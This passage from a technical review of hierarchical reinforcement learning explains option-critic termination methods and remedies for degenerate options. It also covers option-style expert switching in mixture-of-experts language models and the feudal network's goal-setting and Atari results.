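Later work tried to set the cost automatically. One approach makes it depend on how long the option has been running, with a strong penalty for ending a short option and almost none for ending a long one. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* objects that duration is poor evidence of quality, since an option can last a long time and still be the wrong one for the current state. It bases the cost on the values instead:

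C(s, o) = max{0, Q(s, o) − the value of the best other option in s}

The termination update then uses C + γA. Suppose the upper level is greedy and the running option is worth 0.9, while the best other option is worth 0.8. A is still zero, but C is 0.1, so β falls. If the two values are swapped, C is zero and γA is about −0.1, so β rises. Adding C fixes the one-sided update because C compares the running option only with the other options, whereas the maximum in the original advantage includes the running option itself.

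The agent can't learn this cost by maximising its return, because any cost lowers the return, so the best cost would be zero. The method therefore trains a separate function to match the formula, using the critic's current values.

In the Pinball task, the experimenters moved the target after 250 episodes. The new agent succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes with the new target, against 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. This is the desired result, since an option that used to lead to the target should lose its protection as soon as its value drops. The evidence is limited. Each method had ten runs, the tests covered only Pinball and the four-rooms grid, and every method reached the goal in all the final tests in the grid. It is also unknown whether learning converges, because the cost affects the values that determine the cost. And if two options are equally good, C and A are both zero,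 so nothing encourages the agent to stay with either.

### Making the end of an option predictable

*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains termination functions to make the state where an option ends as predictable as possible, rather than to increase the task reward. Options still use the task reward to learn which actions to take. The idea is that an option with a predictable end point is easier to plan with, just as "walk to the east doorway" is a more useful instruction than "walk for a while".

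They measured predictability by entropy:

H(X | o) = − Σₓ p(x | o) log p(x | o)

where p(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x. The agent minimises this quantity. If an option always ends at the east doorway, its entropy is zero. If it ends at each of the four doorways equally often, the entropy is 2 bits, and if it is equally likely to end in any of the grid's 104 free cells, the entropy is about 6.7 bits.

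The probabilities are averages over all the states in which the option starts. This discourages one-step options because the end points of an option that stops at once are as scattered as its starting points, so its entropy is high, even though its end point is perfectly predictable from any single starting cell.

To adjust β, the agent needs to know where the option is likely to end from each state. Write P(x | s) for the probability that an option now in s ends in x. It satisfies a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

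P(x | s) = β(s) · [1 if x = s, otherwise 0] + (1 − β(s)) × the average of P(x | s′) over the next state s′

An option either stops in state s or continues and ends wherever it would end from the next state. The agent can therefore learn P with the same methods it uses to learn values. This makes P a second critic, which predicts where the option will end without using reward.

After each run of an option, the agent goes back over the states it passed through. For a state x on the way to the final state, the main part of the update is

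log p(x | o) − log p(final state | o)

If the option typically ends in x 20% of the time and in this run's final state only 5% of the time, the difference in log probabilities is log 4, which is positive, so β rises in x. If the option ends in x less often than in the final state, β falls in x and the option becomes more likely to continue through it. The option therefore ends more often in states where it already ends often, until it ends in a small region. Another term corrects for the state in which the run began.

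Harutyunyan and colleagues compared this method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in a four-rooms grid that the agents saw as images. The goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. Only the upper level could observe the goal, so the options had to be useful for more than one goal. The termination critic produced options that usually ended in one or a few compact areas. With the deliberation cost, β tended to go to 0 or 1 everywhere, so options either never ended or ended at every step. The termination critic also learned faster on average, but that average included every setting tried, even badly chosen costs. This shows that the termination critic needs less tuning, but it is weaker evidence of how the two methods compare at their best.

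In a planning test, the experimenters combined sets of four options with primitive actions, ran ten sweeps of value computation, and averaged the values over all possible goals. Sets with more predictable end points generally did better, which supports the underlying idea. Options learned with a deliberation cost were only slightly better than primitive actions alone, while those learned with the termination critic did about as well as the better sets of handmade options with randomly placed end points.

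The objective does not distinguish useful end states from useless ones. Any single end state gives zero entropy, whether it is a doorway or a useless corner, and the method settles on whichever one the option already reaches often. The objective also allows two options to end in the same place. An option that never ends would satisfy it trivially; Harutyunyan and colleagues did not observe this, but they had no general way to rule it out. The method must also learn P for pairs of states, which is difficult when the states are images. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) replaced P with a network that uses an option's start and end states to predict which option was running. This is feasible in more environments, and the objective rewards options for being different from one another.

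### Expert sets in language models

In a video game, the deliberation cost is mainly a way to keep options long, because picking a new option takes the agent almost no extra computation. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applied option-critic's termination rule to a problem where switching uses significant resources.

Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the router's choice changes often. In the three models that Shen and Henderson measured, it changed at 94% to 100% of tokens. If the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's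 memory, the system has to keep fetching them from slower storage.

Shen and Henderson trained gpt-oss-20b to work with a smaller set of experts for many tokens at a time. The parts of the option framework correspond as follows:

- An option is a set of 16 (or, in a harder version, eight) of a layer's 32 experts. The router may use only experts in the current set.
- The intra-option policy is the language model itself, restricted to those experts, and a primitive action is the next token.
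- The termination function is a small network in each layer. It takes the layer's internal state and the current set as input and outputs the probability of replacing the set.
- The deliberation cost η stands for the time needed to load new experts.

Each option is a set of 16 experts chosen from 32. There are about 600 million such sets, so the controller can't keep a separate value for each one. It combines descriptions of the experts in a set into a description of the whole set, then uses that to estimate the option's value. The termination update is the 2017 version, with A + η.

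The reward measures how well the restricted model imitates the original. For each token, it is the original model's log-probability minus the restricted model's. Training adjusts the controller and also makes small changes to the language model so that it performs better with fewer experts.

These are the results with 16 experts, on 200 questions each from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MMMLU (its multilingual version). For the original model, the switching rate is how often its router would need an expert outside a set of 16.

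| | MATH | MMLU | MMMLU | Tokens with a switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 71.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 55–59% |
| η = 0.02 | 64.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% | about 4% |
| η = 0.03 | 58.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% | 1.3–1.4% |
| η = 0.04 | 55.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% | 1.2% |
| Best fixed set of 16 | 53.5% | 55.5% | 48.0% | none |

With the lowest switching penalty, a layer kept the same set of experts for about 25 tokens on average, and the model retained about 90% of its original accuracy. A higher penalty reduced switching further but also lowered accuracy. With only eight experts, accuracy dropped sharply, falling to 27.5% on MATH at the lowest penalty, though this was still higher than the 11.5% achieved with the best fixed set of eight.

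Keeping 16 experts per layer in fast memory would reduce the model's memory use by about 37%, but Shen and Henderson did not build a system that achieves this. One obstacle is that the layers switch experts at different times. If the 24 layers switched independently, each at 4% of tokens, at least one would need new experts at more than 60% of tokens. Switching all the layers together would be easier for the hardware, but the controller would have to choose among far more combinations.

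The cost is still picked by hand, as in the Atari experiments, though here an engineer could in principle derive it from measured loading times. The comparison with fixed sets also favours the new method, because Shen and Henderson trained their model to work with fewer experts but did no such training for the fixed sets. Some of the gain may come from this extra training rather than from learning when to switch. They trained each setting only once, and with 200 questions per test, most of the accuracy figures are uncertain by six or seven percentage points in either direction. The figures are precise enough to distinguish the lowest cost from the best fixed set on MMLU, but the differences between neighbouring costs could be due to chance.

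## Why learned options become redundant or stop learning

Options that last for many steps can still be useless. One option may take over the whole task, which leaves the upper level with nothing to choose. Or several options may learn the same behaviour, so the choice between them makes no difference. In both cases the agent acts like a flat agent, but with the added complexity of a hierarchy.

In *Attention Option-Critic*, Chunduru and Precup (2022) trained option-critic with four options in the four-rooms grid. In the run they show, the agent used one option 88% of the time, another 12% of the time, and the other two never. Each option's usage averaged about 25% over ten runs, but only because the dominant option varied from run to run.

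In the master's thesis *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, Kamat (2020) found the same pattern with two options in simulated robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, one option soon stopped ending, and the agent hardly ever picked the other. But both options stayed in use in Miniworld, a set of 3D navigation tasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes an option that grew to cover a whole navigation task, and attributes this to badly chosen hyperparameters.

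### How one option takes over

After each step, option-critic updates only the option that is running. Suppose two options, A and B, start out equally good, and the upper level picks the one with the higher estimated value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A few lucky updates put A slightly ahead. The agent now picks A 95% of the time, so if both options run equally long, A gets 19 times as many updates as B. A then improves faster, and B becomes less and less likely to catch up. *Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021) calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

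Suppose option A has a higher value than option B, so the agent chooses A more often and B gets less training. Kamat points out that the termination update makes this imbalance worse. Whenever B runs, its value is below A's, so the update makes B more likely to stop, and B gets even less training. A deliberation cost, which penalizes switching options, doesn't help because it also makes the agent slower to leave A.

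The neglected option can also hurt performance. For example, a hopping robot has to be balanced when it lands, but an error in the value estimates may make the agent switch to B just before landing. B has had little training in that situation, so the robot falls. Kamat suggests that this is why option-critic's scores dipped late in training on some walking and hopping tasks.

Options can become duplicates because they all maximise the same return. The best action in a given state is therefore normally the same for every option. If every option learned perfectly, they would differ only where several actions were equally good.

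### Rewarding diversity

Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, a paper based on the same work as the thesis, added a bonus to the task reward:

(1 − τ) × task reward + τ × diversity bonus

The bonus measures how far apart the options' action probabilities are in the current state. Its weight, τ, was 0.7 in HalfCheetah and 0.2 in the other robot tasks. The bonus depends on the state but not on the action taken there, so it works indirectly, by training the agent to seek out states where its options differ.

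In HalfCheetah, the bonus raised the score by almost 2,000 points. The option-critic agent had learned to flip over and slide along on its back, while the new agent nearly always ran upright. But the bonus alone did not stop one option from taking over, because the termination update was still the old one. Kamat and Precup therefore replaced that as well. Their new rule maximises the average of

β(s, o) × D(s)

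where D(s) is the bonus in state s minus its recent average, divided by its standard deviation. If the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.5, a state with a bonus of 2.0 has D = +2, so options become more likely to stop there. A state with a bonus of 0.5 has D = −1, so they become less likely to stop. Since D averages zero, the rule can't push β towards 1 everywhere.

With both changes, the agent kept using both options. On Humanoid, the hardest of the robot tasks, it scored about 2,500 points more than option-critic and 800 more than PPO, the flat method, averaged over 20 runs. It learned more slowly at first in most of the robot tasks because it had two options to train rather than one, and adding more options increased the experience it needed. In the four-rooms grid and Miniworld, where rewards are rare, the experimenters used the bonus only to decide where options should stop.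 They left it out of the reward because the agent might have pursued diversity instead of the goal.

### A separate mask for each option

Chunduru and Precup gave each option an attention mask, a list of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the entries of the observation. Each option's policy, termination function and value depend only on the masked observation.

In their version of the four-rooms grid, the observation is a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other cell. If an option's mask is 0 at some cell, the option's input there is all zeros, so it can't tell that cell from any other masked cell. Each option's mask is therefore its own form of state abstraction. The mask also acts like a soft initiation set. The option can't learn a high value for one particular masked cell, so the upper level tends to choose another option there.

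Training adjusts the masks to maximise

the option's value − 4 × overlap − 2 × roughness

Overlap measures how similar the options' masks are. Roughness measures how much each mask changes between successive states, so penalising it makes the agent switch options less often.

With four options, the agent learned faster than option-critic, and in the example run it used them 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time. It learned more slowly when Chunduru and Precup assigned each option to one room by hand instead of letting it learn the masks, probably because it then needed all four options to be good. With eight options, the diversity penalty could spread them too thinly. Some of those runs did not finish learning in time, and the published learning curve excludes them. The weights also needed tuning. The Atari experiments used a different measure of diversity with a weight of 500, and the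 agent scored only slightly better than option-critic.

### Updating every option

The remedy from Klissarov and Precup targets the feedback itself. After each action, the agent updates the policies of all the options, weighting each by the probability that it would have been running:

weight of o = β × (probability that the upper level picks o) + (1 − β) × [1 if o was already running, otherwise 0]

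where β is the probability that the previous option stops. Suppose β is 0.4 and the upper level picks either of two options equally often. The previous option has a weight of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the other has a weight of 0.2. Over many visits, option-critic would divide its updates in the same proportion, but the other option would get a full update one time in five and nothing in between. Now it gets a small update every time, and it can learn from actions that the first option took. An option that the upper level almost never picks still has a weight close to zero.

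In the four-rooms grid, the new agent matched option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes. In a modified robot walking task, it scored 617 with two options and 535 with eight. A variant of option-critic that learns where to start each option also did worse with more options, scoring 326 with two and 212 with eight.

Sharing experience among options can also make them more alike. This happened in the grid when the agent updated every option at every step, so Klissarov and Precup made it update them all only part of the time. They found no clear loss of diversity in a task that used a simple function approximator instead of a table. Some runs still degenerated, and in 2025 Klissarov and colleagues called a general solution to degeneracy an open research problem.

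### Does learned termination help?

These remedies are meant to keep several options in use and distinct from each other. Liu and Jing asked why having several options helps option-critic. They varied the number of options, the termination rule and the randomness of the options' actions separately, which earlier experiments had not done.

They mainly used the original four-rooms task, which has 103 cells besides the goal. They tested five levels of disturbance, from none to a 50% chance of landing in a random cell, with 350 training runs per setting. The reward was either 1 at the goal (the sparse reward) or −1 for every step (the constant penalty). For their main comparisons, they froze the trained agent, removed any added randomness inside the options and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly, up to a limit of 1,000, so luck during testing couldn't affect the results.

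The termination gradient approaches a rule that continues an option only if Q(s, o) is greater than V(s). If the upper level is greedy, V(s) is the highest Q(s, o) of any option, so no option meets this condition and the agent behaves exactly as if every option lasted one step.

The rule can do harm if the upper level explores but the termination test does not. Liu and Jing proved this for an upper level that adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. They measured the harm as regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 1/2. Each option has two equivalent actions, and the agent tries each action once. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so its estimated value is 0. The bonus later leads the upper level to propose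 the good option again, but the termination test compares the raw estimates, 0.5 and 0, and keeps the bad option running. The agent never collects the data that would correct its estimate, and it loses an average reward of 1/4 per step.

Over T steps, the expected regret in this example is at least (T − 2)/64. If options always stop, it is at most about 64 ln T + 2. The lower bound overtakes the upper bound at about 44,000 steps, and at a million steps they are about 15,600 and 890.

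The proof describes a worst case, and Liu and Jing also give an example in which the termination rule does better because it keeps the agent from wasting steps on a bad option. Option-critic itself explores by picking random options, not by adding bonuses. The proof is consistent with Sutton and colleagues' result that interrupting options improves a plan, because that result assumes correct values and a fixed upper-level policy.

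In the experiments, adding options helped almost as much when every option had to stop after one step. Under the constant cost, going from one option to eight reduced the expected number of steps from 962 to 117 with learned termination and from 963 to 122 with one-step options. Under the sparse reward, the effect of learned termination on the average number of steps late in training depended on the number of options. Learned termination reduced the average by 12% to 24% with two options, depending on the disturbance, made little difference with four, and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. It therefore can't explain why adding options helps.

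### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing traced the problem to the options' own policies. They call an option necrotic in a state if its policy has committed to an action there that no optimal policy would take.

At the very low softmax temperature of the original experiment, a single update can make an option commit to one action in a state, even when the advantage is as small as 0.032. The option can hardly recover afterwards, because the size of an update is proportional to the advantage and to one minus the action's probability. Both are now close to zero, since the option almost always takes this action and its value in that state is therefore practically the action's value. Another action could produce a large update, but the option almost never tries one.

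To test for necrosis, the experimenters list the acceptable actions in each cell. Under the constant cost, these are the moves that shorten the path to the goal, and 65 of the 103 cells have two such moves. An option is necrotic in a cell if its preferred action isn't on the list. Under the sparse reward, it is instead necrotic if it gives the acceptable actions a combined probability below 1%.

If this is the fault, making options try other actions should repair it. Under the sparse reward, random actions in the second half of training did this for a single option, and Liu and Jing ran the same test with more options. For the constant cost, they trained separate agents with and without random actions, and all options stopped after one step. These are the expected steps to the goal, averaged over the five levels of disturbance:

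| Options | Sparse reward, no random actions | Sparse reward, 10% random | Constant cost, no random actions | Constant cost, 10% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Without random actions, more options help a great deal. With them, a single option does best under both rewards.

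The extreme settings of the original experiment are only part of the cause. In a version with neural networks, where the agent controlled its acceleration, the softmax temperature was 500 times higher, but an agent with a single option still took 970 steps on average, close to the limit of 1,000. Random actions reduced this to 250, and a reward for keeping the policy random reduced it to 156. With that reward, using eight options instead of one increased the average to 221.

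### Redundant coverage

If most options are faulty, having more of them makes it less likely that all are wrong in the same place. Liu and Jing measured this under the constant cost with the strongest disturbance. Whether the agent had one option or eight, an average option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, so extra options did not improve the individual ones. But the share of cells where every option was necrotic fell from 59% to 4%:

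| Options | Every option necrotic | Same, if each option chose at random | A good option exists but the upper level prefers a bad one | Expected steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The third column gives the error rate expected if each option picked one of the four directions at random. A random pick is wrong half the time in the 65 cells with two acceptable moves and three quarters of the time in the other 38, which gives 59.2% overall. For several options, the calculation raises 1/2 and 3/4 to the number of options to get the chance that all of them are wrong. The measured figures match these almost exactly, so in this setting the options' preferences were about as good as random guesses, and eight options gave the upper level eight guesses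 per cell to choose from.

Differences in difficulty between cells could also explain at least some of the overlap that Liu and Jing infer in the options' failures. They calculate that eight independent options with a failure rate of 59% should all fail in only 1.5% of cells, but this assumes that every cell is equally hard. Accounting for cells with only one acceptable move raises the figure to 3.9% for independent guesses.

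The fall from 59% to 4% therefore comes from a setting where the options had learned very little. Under the sparse reward, where a single option did much better, the share fell from 47.5% to 3.3%.

### What the diagnosis means for the remedies

The results give some support to attention masks. With eight options, the agent's main problem became the upper level's failure to pick good options rather than a lack of them, and Liu and Jing note that attention addresses this kind of error. They are more sceptical of diversity for its own sake. Options that fail in different places are useful while the options are faulty, but an agent whose options explore properly has to divide its experience among them for little benefit. This is consistent with Kamat and Precup's finding that learning was slower with more options.

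The all-option update could in principle repair necrosis, though Liu and Jing did not test it. An option that has committed to going left learns almost nothing from going left again. If another option goes right and the agent updates both from that experience, the stuck option gets information about an alternative. The repair would be slow if the upper level rarely picks the stuck option, and the shared updates would tend to make the options copies of each other.

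The proof about termination covers only rules that maximise the return. It doesn't apply to the deliberation cost, the termination critic or the diversity-based rule, which have other objectives. Liu and Jing nevertheless regard the first two as stopgaps, because they keep the termination probability β low without removing its original tendency to rise.

It is harder to tell how much necrosis matters outside this grid, because the test requires a list of acceptable actions for every state, which nobody has for an Atari game. The original Atari agent and the agents in the three remedy experiments with neural networks also had some pressure to keep their policies random, so they may have suffered less from necrosis.

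### Evidence that options specialise usefully

Researchers who defend learned options often point to what the options do. In a task where an agent must unlock a door, *Context-Specific Representation Abstraction for Deep Option Learning* (2021) found separate options for getting the key, opening the door and going to the door. Klissarov and Precup trained a four-legged robot that used one option to walk forward and another to get around walls. Of the two options Kamat and Precup trained in a Miniworld task, one turned on the spot until the goal came into view, and the other then moved towards it.

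Options that merely guess would be unlikely to behave like this. But dividing the work sensibly among options doesn't necessarily improve performance. In that Miniworld task, the agent did only about as well as flat PPO. To show that the division helps, an experiment needs to compare the agent with one that has the same policies but can't keep one running from one step to the next.

*Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues, 2020) compared three agents. One chose again among several policies at every step, much like an agent whose options always stop, another could continue with the same option, and the third was flat. The paper's training method works out afterwards, from the recorded actions, how likely each option was to have been running. If two options were equally likely beforehand and the action had a probability of 0.8 under the first and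 0.2 under the second, the probability that the first was running is 0.8. All the options can then learn from the same experience, whichever one was in control.

Wulfmeier and colleagues found that performance improved both with several policies and with the ability to continue using one, especially when a simulated robot had to handle objects using camera images. This is better evidence for lasting options than pictures of specialised behaviour, and it conflicts with Liu and Jing's results if those are taken to apply generally. Wulfmeier and colleagues used much harder tasks than finding a doorway, and their training method limited how far the policies could change in each update, which guards against the sudden commitments seen in the grid. Liu and Jing also kept the goal in one place throughout, so their experiments could not show whether reusing a skill helps in a new task.

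## How a feudal network sets goals and follows them

In the feudal network of Vezhnevets and colleagues (FuN), the Manager outputs a new goal at every step, and the Worker picks a primitive action that depends on the most recent goals. FuN has no list of options and no termination functions. The two levels learn at the same time, but only the Worker receives the intrinsic reward.

### From a screen to an action

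When one screen of an Atari game arrives, the network turns it into an action in six stages:

1. An encoder with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer turns the screen into 256 numbers. Both levels use this output.
2. Another layer turns the 256 numbers into the Manager's latent state, s.
3. The Manager's recurrent network, which also has a memory of earlier steps, takes s as input and outputs a vector. Dividing this vector by its length gives the goal g, which therefore has length 1 and specifies only a direction.
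4. The network adds up the goals from the last ten steps and multiplies the sum by a matrix of learned weights, φ. The result, w, is a list of 16 numbers.
5. The Worker's own recurrent network takes the encoder's output and produces a matrix U, with one row of 16 numbers for each primitive action.
6. Each action's score is the product of its row and w (multiply the matching entries and add them up). A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

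If w had two numbers instead of 16, it might be (1, 0), and the rows might be (1, 0.5) for "left" and (−1, 0.5) for "right." The scores would then be 1 for left and −1 for right, so the Worker would go left 88% of the time. If the goals all pointed the opposite way, w would be (−1, 0), and the Worker would go right 88% of the time.

The sum in stage 4 makes the Worker's behaviour change gradually, since each new goal replaces only one of about ten. In option-critic, by contrast, behaviour can change completely from one step to the next when an option stops. However, if recent goals point in opposite directions, they cancel out in the sum, so w is close to zero and the Worker acts almost at random.

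The multiplication by φ has no bias (a constant added regardless of the input), which stops the Worker from ignoring the Manager. Early in training, the goals are noise with respect to the task, so a Worker that ignored them might well earn more reward. With a bias b, training could shrink the weights in φ to zero and leave w = b at every step. The action scores would then be U times a constant, which is an ordinary flat policy. Without a bias, shrinking the weights to zero makes w zero too, and every action becomes equally likely, so the Worker can only act sensibly by using the goals.

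This doesn't guarantee that the goals are informative. If the Manager sends nearly the same goal all the time, w is still nearly constant, and the Worker can learn a flat policy that treats it as fixed.

### How the Manager learns

The Manager's update compares each goal with what happened over the next c steps. This number c is the Manager's horizon, and Vezhnevets and colleagues set it to ten. Write s(t) and g(t) for the latent state and the goal at step t, and θ for the weights that produce the goal. The update moves θ along

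(R − V) × ∂cos(s(t + c) − s(t), g(t))/∂θ

R is the discounted task return from step t onwards and V is the Manager's estimate of it, so R − V estimates the advantage. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the latent state has only two entries. The Manager sends the goal (1, 0), and over the next ten steps the latent state moves by (3, 4). This movement has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its cosine with the goal is 0.6. The update turns the goal towards (0.6, 0.8) if the advantage is positive and away from it if the advantage is negative.

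To put numbers on this, the gradient of the cosine at (1, 0) is (0, 0.8). With an advantage of +0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the goal becomes (1, 0.2), or about (0.98, 0.20) after rescaling to length 1. Its cosine with the movement rises from 0.6 to about 0.75. With an advantage of −0.5, the goal becomes about (0.98, −0.20) and the cosine falls to 0.43. (Training really changes the network's weights, so the goal moves only roughly like this.)

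FuN's update credits the movement that came before a good return, so the Manager can learn from a Worker that follows goals badly. An ordinary policy gradient would treat the goal as the Manager's action and, after a good return, make the goal (1, 0) more likely, even though the Worker did something else.

The update also treats the latent states as fixed. Otherwise, training could raise the cosine similarity by changing how the network encodes the screens until every movement matched the goal.

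### The Worker's reward for following goals

At step t, the Worker's intrinsic reward is

(1/c) Σᵢ cos(s(t) − s(t − i), g(t − i))

where i runs from 1 to c. For each of the last ten goals, the formula takes the movement since the Manager sent that goal, measures how well it agrees with the goal, and averages the results. With a horizon of two steps, if the movement since the previous step had a cosine of 0.6 and the movement since the step before that had a cosine of 1, the reward would be 0.8.

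The Worker maximises the task return plus α times the intrinsic return, where α is between 0 and 1. It learns by a standard actor-critic method with its own critic. The Manager and Worker can use different discount factors. In most of the Atari experiments, the Worker's was 0.95, which leaves a reward 100 steps away with only 0.6% of its weight. The Manager's was 0.95 or 0.99, and at 0.99 it gives distant rewards much more weight than the Worker does.

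Goals are directions because a Worker can more reliably push the latent state in some direction than bring it to an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, "swim up for air" makes sense almost anywhere on the screen. The drawback is that a direction doesn't specify a distance, so a movement of (0.3, 0.4) earns the same reward as one of (3, 4), and the Worker never finishes a goal.

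### Why the gradient stops at the goal

Every stage from the screen to the action is differentiable, so Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained the whole network on the Worker's actions, with the gradient running back through the goal into the Manager. They deliberately stopped the gradient at the goal, so the Worker's learning signal adjusts φ but does not reach the Manager.

If the gradient passed from the Worker to the Manager through the goal, the goal would become whatever code helped the Worker choose actions. The vector (0.6, 0.8) might mean "press fire" on one screen and "go left" on another. It would no longer describe a change in the state, so a reward for moving in that direction would make no sense. With the gradient blocked, the Manager can raise the return only by finding directions that tend to come before high returns.

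### What the update assumes about the Worker

Vezhnevets and colleagues call their update a transition policy gradient. It skips the Worker's individual actions and treats the Manager as if it chose directly where the state will be c steps later.

They start with a Manager that picks behaviours lasting exactly c steps. Each behaviour leads to a probability distribution over end states, p(s(t + c) | s(t), g(t)). Combining the Manager's choice with this distribution gives a "transition policy", whose actions are the end states themselves. The policy gradient theorem applies to it as it does to any policy, and gives the average of

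(R − V) × ∂log p(s(t + c) | s(t), g(t))/∂θ

Using this requires a formula for p. FuN assumes that the direction of movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve for directions, centred on the goal. The probability density is proportional to exp(cos(s(t + c) − s(t), g(t))), so movement exactly along the goal is about 7.4 times as likely as movement in the opposite direction. Its logarithm is the cosine plus a constant, which gives the Manager's update above. A more tightly clustered distribution would only multiply the gradient by a constant.

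So the update is exact if the Worker tends to move in the direction the Manager sets. It doesn't at the start of training, but the intrinsic reward uses the same cosine and so encourages it to. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the assumption should therefore become reasonable over time. However, the Worker also pursues the task reward, which may lead it in a different direction, and it never follows a single goal for ten steps, because a new goal enters the sum at every step. The derivation is better read as a motivation for the update than as a proof that it follows the true gradient.

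### A memory that works at a tenth of the speed

Both levels use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step and learns what to keep. The Manager's version, the dilated LSTM, splits its memory into ten groups. It updates one group per step, in order, and returns to the first at step 11. All the groups use the same weights, and the output at each step pools the last ten outputs.

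Each group therefore changes only once in ten steps and can hold information for longer, while the network still processes every screen. This also makes training easier. To learn what to remember, the algorithm has to trace errors back through earlier steps, and the error signal tends to explode or fade over a long chain of updates. FuN traced errors back through 400 steps, but each group updated only 40 times in that span. The flat baseline, which used an ordinary LSTM, normally went back 40 steps and did much worse when Vezhnevets and colleagues increased this to 100.

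The Manager's horizon of ten steps covers about two thirds of a second of play. The agents repeated every action for four frames, so ten steps last 40 frames. The Manager can account for longer periods only through its memory and its discount factor.

### Results on Atari games

The flat baseline used the same encoder and learning algorithm (A3C) as FuN and had about the same number of parameters. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained each method 100 times with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate. The learning curves average only the five runs with the highest final scores.

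This treats both methods alike, but it measures their best performance after a large search. A method that usually fails but occasionally does very well would look excellent. FuN also had three randomly drawn settings, while the baseline had two.

The most prominent result came from Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly traps and very few rewards. To earn 400 points in the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull, fetch a key and return to a door. The flat agent needed more than 300 million steps to reach that score and didn't improve on it until about 900 million. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps, went on to several other rooms and scored up to 2,600. The flat agent had an even broader search over settings in this game, but its discount factor was 0.99, while FuN's Manager used 0.999. A discount factor of 0.999 keeps 90% of a reward's weight after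 100 steps, so some of the gap may come from the Manager giving more weight to distant rewards.

To interpret the goals, the experimenters took each goal from the first room and looked for the later screen that best matched its direction. A few screens came up repeatedly, including one with the player at the ladder and one with the player at the key. These two are close to subgoals that other researchers had written by hand for the same game.

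Results on ten further games were mixed:

| Games | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar | FuN far ahead |
| Frostbite | FuN ahead by a factor of seven |
| Enduro | Every flat agent failed completely |
| Hero, Space Invaders | No difference |
| Seaquest, Breakout | Flat agent with a discount factor of 0.95 best |
| Alien | Flat agent ahead |

In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to accelerate and steer for a long time before the first reward. Seaquest and Breakout reward quick reactions, and the flat agent did best on them with the lower of its two discount factors. This pattern fits the idea that a Manager helps when rewards come long after the decisions that led to them.

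FuN's score on Montezuma's Revenge is now far below the best. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists 8,152 for a flat agent with a bonus for unfamiliar screens and 43,791 for Go-Explore, which saves promising game states and returns to them. The paper's own method also restores saved states. It searches with mostly random actions, favouring states with high scores and then unfamiliar ones, and trains a policy on the best routes it finds, which averages 196,312. These scores aren't directly comparable with FuN's, because the training budgets and game settings differ and FuN couldn't return to saved states. But none of these three agents has a Manager, and all of them explore deliberately, which FuN hardly does apart from occasionally sending a random goal.

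### Memory tasks

Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested FuN in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. In the water maze, modelled on an experiment with rats, the agent has to find a platform hidden under the water. Each time it finds the platform, the agent restarts from a random place but the platform doesn't move, so remembering its location helps. In the T-maze, one of two objects gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and the agent has to remember which is which over repeated visits. A variant of this task changes the length of the corridors. In the non-match task, the agent sees an object in one room and then has to choose between two objects in the next room, picking the one that differs from the first.

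FuN learned faster than the flat agent and reached a higher reward in all four tasks. In the water maze, it searched widely at first. After finding the platform, it circled the pool at the right distance from the wall until it hit the platform again. The flat agent circled at about the same radius every time, apparently without using its memory.

These results are weaker evidence about the value of goals than the Atari results. FuN's training traced errors back through 400 steps, compared with the flat agent's usual 40, which should help in any memory task. A fairer test of the hierarchy would compare FuN with a flat agent that can learn over equally long stretches. The closest comparison in the paper is with a flat agent that used the dilated LSTM and was trained through 400 steps. It generally did worse than both FuN and the ordinary flat agent, so the dilated LSTM isn't enough by itself,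 though it may explain why the Manager is good at remembering.

### Removing one part at a time

The ablations, experiments that remove or replace a single part, show which of these ideas matter:

- **Goals trained through the Worker.** With the gradient passing into the Manager and no intrinsic reward, the network had the same structure but its goals had no fixed meaning. It did much worse.
- **Ordinary policy gradient.** Here the Manager drew each goal from a bell curve and made successful goals more likely. This was also much worse.
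- **Absolute goals.** The Manager specified a point in the latent space instead of a direction, with a matching reward for the Worker. Performance again fell well short of the full network's.
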